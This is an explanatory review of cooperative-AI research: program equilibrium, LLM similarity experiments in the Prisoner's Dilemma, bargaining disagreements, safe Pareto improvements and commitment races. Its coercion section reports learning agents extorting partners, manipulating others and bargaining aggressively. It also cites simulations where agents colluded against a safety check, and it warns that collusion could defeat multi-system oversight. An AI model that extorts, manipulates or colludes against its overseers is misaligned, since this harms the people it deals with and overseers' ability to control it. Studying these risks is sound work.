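The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage. After that, they read it much less, although the agents still adapted to each other between stages. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on short programs similar to tit for tat, which need only the opponent's earlier moves.

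This is sensible behaviour in a ten-round game, where past moves already provide a reason to cooperate. So the experiment doesn't show models discovering the cooperation that transparency makes possible in a single round. A stricter test would use a single round, so that a program could respond only to its opponent's code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types of agent would spread if successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. They call the results approximate program equilibria, but they compared only three types of agent, and Tennenholtz's definition requires that no other program would do better.

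*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) presents the same basic idea, that language models can interpret programs well enough to make program equilibrium practical. Its motivation comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, and its method improves programs through "textual gradients", written feedback that replaces a numerical gradient. The paper acknowledges that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner were first. Researchers starting from opposite sides reached the same idea within months, which suggests that language models have made the old division between readable programs and trained agents less important.

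### Agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), most of them Google researchers, make a more theoretical attempt to connect the two. They object to ordinary reinforcement learning's assumptions that the environment stays the same while an agent learns, which is false when other agents in it are learning too, and that the agent stands outside its environment. They instead treat the agent as part of the world it reasons about, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI call embedded agency.

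An embedded agent in their theory holds beliefs about "universes", each of which includes both the agent's own policy and its surroundings. The agent is unsure which policy it is running, so its choice is evidence about its own policy and about any other agent that might be running the same one.

Suppose an agent in the cap-trading game assigns probability *s* to the other player running the same program, and 1 − *s* to the two programs being unrelated. It thinks that any program is equally likely to cooperate or defect. It then expects the other player to cooperate with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 if it cooperates itself, and (1 − *s*)/2 if it defects. The difference is *s*, and given the game's payoffs, the agent will cooperate if *s* is more than one third. Neither player's move affects the other's in any of the universes the agent considers, so the dependence between the moves exists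 only in its beliefs.

This is evidential decision theory, and Meulemans and colleagues defend it openly. They agree that causal decision theory is right for an agent separate from the system it acts on. But they argue that an embedded agent's deliberation is itself an event in the universe, so treating it as an outside intervention discards useful information about similar agents. They also claim to achieve much of what functional decision theorists want without having to define what would have happened if a fixed program had returned a different output, which nobody has yet done satisfactorily.

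The researchers use Occam's razor to explain why an agent should expect others to resemble it. Two agents that share a program take little more space to describe than one, so an agent that gives more weight to simpler universes also gives more weight to universes with similar agents. The researchers prove that the Solomonoff prior, a standard way of formalising this preference, always links an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about its environment. The proof doesn't establish how strong the link is for a particular pair of agents, so it can't show that two real systems would pass the one-third threshold.

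The theory also requires each agent to regard the true universe as possible from the start. This is difficult because the true universe contains other agents with beliefs about that agent. Enlarging one agent's set of possibilities changes its behaviour, which may then fall outside another agent's set. Meulemans and colleagues overcome this with a method that builds on reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. Such an oracle can answer questions about agents that consult it without falling into an endless loop.

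If the requirement is met, the agents converge to what the researchers call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent does the best it can given its beliefs, and what it observes nearly matches what it expects. Its beliefs can still be wrong about actions it never tries. For example, an agent might believe that departing from its usual policy would be a sign that it lives in a bad universe, so it never departs and never learns otherwise. The researchers prove that beliefs of this kind can keep an agent on any fixed policy, presumably including constant defection.

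No computer could run these ideal agents, and they must all use the same oracle, which a designer would have to provide before they learn to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart in networks trained to predict both observations and actions, but leave open how well such networks would approximate the ideal agents.

### Telling language models how similar they are

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing language models act on their similarity to the other player. Three of its five authors, including Conitzer, work at the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. The team gave each of nine models a similarity score from 0 to 100 percent and asked it for a move in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, ten times for each score.

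Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine models always defected at a similarity score of 0 and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, then less as the score rose further, until it always defected. GPT-4o often cooperated and often defected at every score.

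Kundu and colleagues summarise the typical reasoning in a new equilibrium concept. A player who considers switching strategies assumes that the other player will make the same switch with probability *b*. When *b* is 0, this gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and when *b* is 1, exact copies choose whatever is best for both. With the researchers' payoffs, full cooperation is the only equilibrium when *b* is above one half. With the cap-trading payoffs, the threshold is one third, because *b* then has the same role as *k*.

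If the similarity is, say, 60 per cent, a model also has to decide what the other player will do in the remaining 40 per cent of cases. Most models assumed that it would defect, while a few assumed that it would do the opposite of their own move. In the cap-trading game, cooperation is worthwhile above a similarity of one third under the first assumption, but only above two thirds under the second. Two models could therefore receive the same score, reason consistently and make different moves.

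The models' written reasoning was mainly about their own payoff and rarely about joint welfare. Arguments like Hofstadter's superrationality became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of cases. GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning tended to follow causal decision theory, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker even at a score of 100 per cent. These findings begin to answer Clifton's question about which decision theory trained agents follow in effect, and the answer varies by model. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory.

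A score is useful only if it measures something relevant. The researchers repeated the test, this time telling the models which benchmark the score came from and including scores based on random coin tosses and die rolls. Only two of the five models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, recognised that the random scores meant nothing, and even they sometimes cooperated when a random score reached 100 per cent. Because *k* is zero for a random score, a model that cooperates on the strength of one gives up half a point in the cap-trading game and gains nothing in return.

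Finally, the researchers had the models play each other using real similarity scores. In one version, a formula determined the score, usually as the rate at which the two models gave the same answers. In the other, each model judged its similarity to its opponent after seeing the opponent's answers and explanations. The table gives the average payoffs in a game where the payoff is 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation.

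| Basis of the score | Formula | Models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality test | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 1.02 | 1.62 |

On the expert questions, the models' answers differed so much that the formula led to almost constant defection. When the models judged similarity for themselves, they considered each other similar anyway and mostly cooperated. This earned them a higher payoff, but their answers don't support the belief that they are similar, and a selfish opponent could exploit it.

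### Shared weights and readable prompts

Many AI agents already run on the same few language models, so a high degree of similarity is realistic. But Kundu and colleagues point out that exact copies would need the same numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt as well as the same weights. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent, for example, could run on one model with opposite instructions. In a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln, which Kundu and colleagues cite, cooperation depended on whether agents expected to reason alike, not on whether they were the same model.

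Letting agents read each other's prompts could supply much of what is missing. An agent that has the same model as its opponent could run the model on the opponent's prompt to see what the opponent would do. This would be close to Oesterheld's grounded FairBot, and would need a similar way to stop the agents from simulating each other forever. It would also avoid having to feed one large network into another, since a prompt is short.

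It is harder to prove that an agent is using the prompt it displays. A principal could show a cooperative prompt and run a selfish one, or add private instructions and memory. The same problem arises with the programs that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents use. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* assumes perfect transparency in its experiments and acknowledges that this may overstate what agents would know outside the laboratory. A company that hosts both agents could confirm what each is running, but then cooperation would depend on trusting that company. Similarity scores need a trustworthy source for the same reason.

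None of these experiments trained language models by reward in a single-round dilemma with real information about the other agent. Such an experiment could do most to settle the question. Researchers could start with models that cooperate at high similarity scores and train each for its own payoff. If the score were a fixed label, cooperating would lower a model's payoff by half a point per unit, and training should remove the cooperation. If the researchers recalculated the score as the models changed, a model that began to defect more would get a lower score, and the other would cooperate less. They could measure *k* directly by altering one model slightly and recording how the other responds, then check whether cooperation lasts when *k* is above one third.

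The experiment would also need models that start out defecting, partners from other developers, and an opponent trained to look similar while defecting. If the models that start out defecting learned to cooperate, designers would only have to provide reliable information about the other agent. If only models that already cooperated kept cooperating, designers would also have to supply the rule, as Oesterheld and colleagues did through pretraining.

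## Disputes over commitment: which agreement, at whose cost, and how useful the research is

Agents that could read each other's source code and make binding commitments would still have to settle which agreement to commit to. Their agreement could harm people outside it, and they could also use their ability to commit to make threats. Researchers also disagree about the extent to which studying these problems makes advanced AI safer.

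### Fair and unfair equilibria

In game theory, a "folk theorem" is a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Under the folk theorem for program equilibrium, which goes back to Tennenholtz's 2004 paper, programs that read each other can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself. In the cap-trading game, a player can guarantee itself at least 0 by keeping its cap, so the programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives both players at least 0.

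Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 1, meets this requirement, and so does a deal in which Row always gives away its cap and Column does so only 40 per cent of the time. Row then gets −0.5 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, and Column gets 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.3. The players can sustain this deal the way two CliqueBots sustain mutual cooperation, by submitting programs that defect unless the other's code is the agreed text. A player who submits anything else gets at most 0, so Row does best to accept the deal, even though it gets only 7 per cent of the combined gains.

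Both deals are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off, so efficiency is no reason to prefer either one. If Row submits the program for the equal deal and Column submits the program for the unequal one, the texts don't match, so both programs defect and the players get nothing.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that players can't tell whether a deal is an improvement unless they know what would happen without it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, nearly everyone expects mutual defection, but in Chicken, each driver may expect the other to swerve, and then neither would accept a coin toss to decide who goes straight. Asking the drivers what they expect doesn't help, because each gains by claiming to expect a win.

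Supporters of source-code cooperation can reply that some ways of comparing programs narrow the choice of agreement. Oesterheld and colleagues, for example, proved that natural similarity scores lead to equal payoffs in certain symmetric games. But many real disputes are not symmetric, and the parties to them may disagree about what equal treatment means.

### Agents with different ideas of fairness

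Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, considered companies that train agents separately and then let them meet. They define a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently. One of their examples is a lopsided version of the choice between two concerts:

| | Column chooses Bach | Column chooses Stravinsky |
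|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A welfare function is a formula that scores outcomes for the pair as a whole. Adding the payoffs favours Bach, by 5 to 4. Counting only the worse-off player's payoff favours Stravinsky, by 2 to 1. Multiplying the payoffs favours tossing a coin that both players can see. The toss gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. All three formulas are impartial, since swapping the players' names would not change the score.

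In a symmetric version, where the payoffs are 3 and 2 at one concert and 2 and 3 at the other, every impartial welfare function selects the coin toss. Impartiality also rules out some extreme demands. If one equilibrium gave payoffs of 15 and 10 and the other gave 1 and 11, no impartial welfare function would select the second. Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases between these two, in which each agent follows a defensible principle but the principles conflict.

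They first tested agents that used Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents from separate training runs cooperated with one another. In the repeated concert game, agents from separate runs learned to choose different concerts, so they often failed to coordinate when paired. Nobody had given these agents a welfare function, so chance events in training were enough to produce incompatible choices.

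Other agents used a version of tit for tat that fits the framework in Clifton's agenda and punishes partners who depart from the welfare-maximising policy. Some of these agents measured welfare as the total reward, and others as the total minus a penalty for inequality. Stastny and colleagues tested them in a version of the Coin Game with two kinds of coin. The players have to collect a Cooperation coin together, and it benefits one of them more. Each player can also collect a Disagreement coin of its own colour without the other's help. Always taking the Cooperation coin gives the highest total, but an agent that penalises inequality would sometimes let the player who gains less take a Disagreement coin.

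In the results table, 0 means that cooperation failed and 1 means the best possible outcome by at least one of the two welfare functions. An agent that "accepts either" can follow both functions.

| First agent | Second agent: total | Second agent: equality | Second agent: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

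Cooperation almost collapsed when the first agent maximised the total and the second aimed for equality, but not when the principles were swapped. This is probably because, in the harmful pairing, the player who gained less took Disagreement coins as compensation and the other punished it for defecting, while in the reverse pairing one player was willing to give compensation that the other didn't seek. If this is right, normative disagreement does most harm when each side's principle favours itself, which may well happen when companies choose principles for their own agents.

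A flexible agent, meaning one that accepts either principle, checks whether its partner is following a different acceptable principle before punishing it. If so, the flexible agent picks again at random from the principles it accepts. Making only one of the two agents flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was. But when a flexible agent meets one that accepts only a single principle, the flexible agent ends up following that principle.

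Stastny and colleagues argue that better design cannot remove this trade-off. Suppose Row's policy belongs to an equilibrium at the Bach concert and Column's to an equilibrium at the Stravinsky concert. When the two policies meet, Row can average at most 2. If Row got more, the row player in the Stravinsky equilibrium could gain by switching to Row's policy, so the Stravinsky equilibrium would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, Column can average at most 1. Each gets no more than it would by giving in, and a partner can exploit any policy flexible enough to beat this limit.

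The agents were small, knew each other's rewards and chose from only two principles, so the experiments show that the problem can occur but not how common it will be. Language models may have absorbed similar ideas of fairness because they learn from much the same text. If agents from several developers who had not consulted each other scored close to 1 in lopsided games, people who regard selection as a major obstacle could reasonably worry less. People who think better commitment devices are enough should reconsider if agents that can read each other and bind themselves perfectly still make incompatible demands.

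### Improvements that don't require a prediction

Safe Pareto improvements are meant to help players who can't agree on what would otherwise happen. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between letting Alice and Bob play Chicken and giving them five dollars each. Whoever is choosing can't tell which is better without knowing how the two would play. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem by keeping the game's structure and raising the payoffs.

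Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate the idea with a version of Chicken in which Column has an extra option, to concede, which gives Row 8 and Column 0. Column would never choose it, because swerving always gives Column more. Before playing, the players sign a binding agreement. Each will secretly write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and what they then do depends on what they wrote.

| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | What they do instead | New payoffs |
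|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | Both swerve with probability 7/12, otherwise both dare | −2, −2 |
| Row "dare", Column "swerve" | 5, 1 | Column concedes and Row pays 3 | 5, 3 |
| Row "swerve", Column "dare" | 1, 5 | Column concedes and Row pays 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | Column concedes and Row pays 4 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This leaves every comparison between options unchanged, so players who reason about payoffs should write down whatever they would have done in the original game. Neither driver is ever worse off, so both can sign even if each was sure of winning.

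The agreement has to keep some risk of a crash. If both players could write "dare" without bad consequences, daring would become more attractive, the players would choose differently, and the guarantee would fail.

In ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, payments between the players can't produce such an improvement if every outcome except the crash has the same total payoff. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider. With the same payoffs as before, the total is 6 unless both drivers dare. The drivers sell the outsider a contract that pays 24 if both write "dare". If both do, they actually swerve, which is worth 3 to each, and each pays the outsider 12. Each driver ends up with −9, the same as after a crash, but the outsider receives the 24 points that the crash would have destroyed. An outsider who expects each driver to write "dare" one time in six would pay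 up to 24/36, or two thirds of a point, for the contract, and the drivers share this money whatever happens.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to programs that read each other. These programs first work out what the players' default programs would do. If the result would be wasteful, they replace it with one that is better for both players, a step the paper calls renegotiation.

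All of these proposals need binding commitments, and the version with written choices also needs players to treat games with the same structure alike. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this second requirement as a formal assumption about games from which players have removed every option that is always worse than another. The assumption is reasonable for players who calculate but less certain for trained networks, since Leibo and colleagues found that the same change in network size had opposite effects in two games with similar payoff tables. Researchers could test the assumption by training agents on Chicken and checking whether they make the same choices in the rewritten version. If the agents often chose differently, supporters would have to drop the word "safe" for such agents.

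Players also still have to choose among safe Pareto improvements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Payments made improvements more frequent and larger, but tended to make it harder to agree on one, because the players could argue about how to divide the gain. Players who fail to agree can still play the original game and lose only the improvement, so safe Pareto improvements lower the stakes of the selection problem but do not solve it.

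### Commitment as a tool for threats

The DeepMind-led agenda has a chapter on how cooperative skills can do harm. Dafoe and colleagues note that criminals cooperate through hidden markets and reputation systems, and that firms collude on prices. They warn, as Clifton and Martin later did, that understanding and commitment can help agents make threats as well as promises. Separating the good skills from the bad is difficult because cooperation often depends on the power to punish, as when the parties to a contract accept penalties for breaking it.

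Their answer is a hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall. They offer three arguments for it:

- Cooperation benefits those who take part by definition, and harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. If the gains in skill are widespread, the benefits will often be larger than the harm.
- Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when both sides have them, as two chess players who both train keep roughly the same balance. Gains in cooperative skill add up.
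- Larger cooperative groups have tended to be more effective than smaller, rivalrous ones, from single cells to organisms and from tribes to states.

The first argument depends on how many people are left out of the agreement. When two firms fix a price, both gain but all their customers pay more, so the secondary effect on customers can easily be larger than the firms' gain. Duclaux and colleagues found in simulations that greater transparency between agents increased cooperation, even where cooperating meant colluding against a safety check.

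The chess comparison fits commitment poorly. If both drivers in Chicken learn to commit to going straight, their threats don't cancel out, and they crash. Dafoe and colleagues accept that their second argument is strongest for coercion that only moves wealth from one party to another. They add that deterrence often makes destructive powers cancel out, and cite the restraint of leaders with nuclear weapons. But that is a single historical case, in which leaders usually had time to back down.

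The historical argument is the weakest of the three as a claim about welfare. It shows that large groups outlasted small ones, but groups also grow by conquest, and a conquered tribe may not be better off.

### Races to commit first

A driver in Chicken can win by visibly committing to go straight, so each driver has a reason to commit early. Each even has a reason to avoid finding out what the other has done, since a driver who learns that the other has committed has to give way. This creates a commitment race, in which the drivers crash if both commit without looking.

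Programs that read each other still face this problem. If one designer submits a careful program that reads its opponent and chooses the best reply, the other designer does best by submitting a program that goes straight without reading anything. The careful program then swerves, and with the agenda's payoffs its designer gets 0.5 while the other gets 1.5. If both designers reason this way, they both submit programs that go straight, and the programs crash.

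Conditional commitment is a possible defence. A program could swerve if the other program's code matches its own and go straight otherwise. Two such programs get 1 each, and a designer who submits anything else gets at most 0.5. But the defence works only if the other designer knows about it before choosing a program. If that designer has already committed to going straight, the conditional program goes straight too, as threatened, and both drivers crash.

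Hammond and colleagues see risks in both too little and too much ability to commit. Agents that cannot make credible commitments miss out on mutual gains, but those that can may threaten and extort others or bind themselves to a mistake. The remedies they list include keeping humans involved, limiting agents' power to commit, and letting agents simulate or inspect each other. Limiting the power to commit would weaken promises as well as threats, while letting agents inspect each other could strengthen both.

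Dafoe and colleagues suggest that multilateral commitments, such as contracts that every party has to sign, may favour cooperation more than commitments that one party makes alone. Threats usually come from one party, so a device that required everyone's consent would be a poor way to make them. But people do sign contracts under pressure, so the distinction helps only if signing is voluntary.

### Evidence of coercion

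Some evidence suggests that agents can learn coercive behaviour without being told to. Meulemans and colleagues found that learning agents extort naive partners. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment by Blumenkamp and Prorok (2021) in which an agent learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel. They also cite Campedelli and co-authors (2024), who found that giving language models roles, without telling them how to act, could lead to coercion or manipulation. In work by Fu and co-authors (2023), repeated play and self-criticism made language models bargain more aggressively.

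Hammond and colleagues are particularly concerned about agents that developers select for outperforming others. In the cap-trading game, a player's lead over the other player is 2*q* − 2*p*. An agent rewarded for its lead would lose two points by cooperating, while an ordinary agent would lose half a point. The first agent would also gain nothing if both players switched from defecting to cooperating.

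Models respond differently to this kind of pressure. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), whose results Hammond and colleagues report, had language models play a repeated social dilemma over several generations, in which later agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude models kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Cooperation among GPT-4 models started at around 70 per cent and fell, and among Gemini models it was often below 60 per cent. Developers have since replaced these models, but the differences suggest that competition does not necessarily destroy cooperation.

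None of this directly tests the agenda's hypothesis, because nobody in these experiments gave a whole population better cooperative skills and measured the total effect on everyone affected. Researchers could do so by giving every agent a stronger commitment device in games that allow threats and include bystanders, then counting the bystanders' payoffs in total welfare. Critics of commitment research should become less worried if total welfare rose in most of the games, but if agents used the device mainly to threaten or collude, supporters of the hypothesis should limit their claim to devices that need everyone's consent.

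### Critch's ratings

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, asked which existing fields could help prevent AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. He published the post on 19 November, less than a month before the DeepMind-led agenda. He scored ten areas, each out of ten, and called the scores "entirely subjective". The table shows six of these areas.

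| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Critch thought technical research could help most by preparing for "governance demands", his term for public and political pressure on companies to make AI fair, accountable or safe. A company can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible if the methods for meeting it are ten years away than if they already exist. He therefore gave high scores to interpretability, accountability and computational social choice, the study of algorithms for group decisions.

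He expected companies to use multi-agent reinforcement learning mostly to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines that could endanger society. He thought the most promising projects were those that get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, because they might prevent conflicts that harm people. But even these projects could help machines cooperate in ways that shut humans out.

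Agent foundations covers decision theory, game theory and the study of reasoning with limited resources. Critch estimated that about half of the world's progress in it came from MIRI, and named Conitzer's and Halpern's groups as the other main centres. He valued the area because it makes researchers question their assumptions about agents, whose decisions will be repeated on a huge scale. To be even 55 per cent sure that a million operations will all be safe, one has to be about 99.99994 per cent sure of each. But this understanding of agents could also help advertisers control public opinion, so he recommended applying the results to fields such as interpretability and accountability.

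The low scores are averages over broad fields, and they understate the value Critch saw in cooperation research. His exception for separately trained agents covers much of the work on opponent shaping and unfamiliar partners. He rated interpretability so highly partly because institutions that rely on AI could become opaque to one another, and he cited work in agent foundations as evidence that transparency helps cooperation. On that view, theorems about readable programs matter mainly because they show why people should build systems that others can inspect.

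### Replies to Critch

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2014 paper on Löbian cooperation, commented on the post that he would have ranked the areas differently. He argued that if developers can make each AI system do what its user wants, people can use such systems in existing firms, governments, markets and democracies. He asked which remaining dangers technical research could address. Sammy Martin, who later gave a seminar with Clifton, defended research on learning agents, arguing that studying them in social dilemmas might reveal a damaging form of coordination early enough for regulators to prevent it.

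Critch later replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant does not make society healthier and could speed up its decline. He wanted systems that fit into society by being transparent and visibly fair. He also wrote that the largest share of his estimated risk of catastrophe came from problems other than individual systems working against their users or creators.

Dafoe and colleagues base their case on the scale of the problems that better cooperation could solve, such as disarmament, climate change and pandemics, where the stakes run to trillions of dollars or millions of lives. The Cooperative AI Foundation makes its case in its first technical report, published in 2025. In it, Hammond and colleagues argue that developers test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact, and that errors tolerable in one system can build up across many. They also point out that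 more and more proposals for safe AI rely on several systems checking each other, and that collusion would defeat these proposals.

The argument about collusion is a strong reply to anyone who thinks work on single systems is enough, because it also concerns the safety of those systems. But the foundation's case does not fully answer Critch, who already thought that most of the existential risk from AI came from the complexity of multi-agent systems. He questioned whether research on training agents would reduce that danger or mostly speed up deployment.

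Evidence could overcome that doubt. If a training method reduced harmful conflict between different companies' agents without making them better at working together against the people overseeing them, Critch's score of 2 for multi-agent reinforcement learning would look too low. Christiano's objection suggests a test of the opposite view. Researchers could have agents that reliably follow their users' instructions negotiate with and without special training in cooperation. If the training made little difference, supporters of Cooperative AI would have to concede that progress on alignment had already provided most of the benefit they expected from it.
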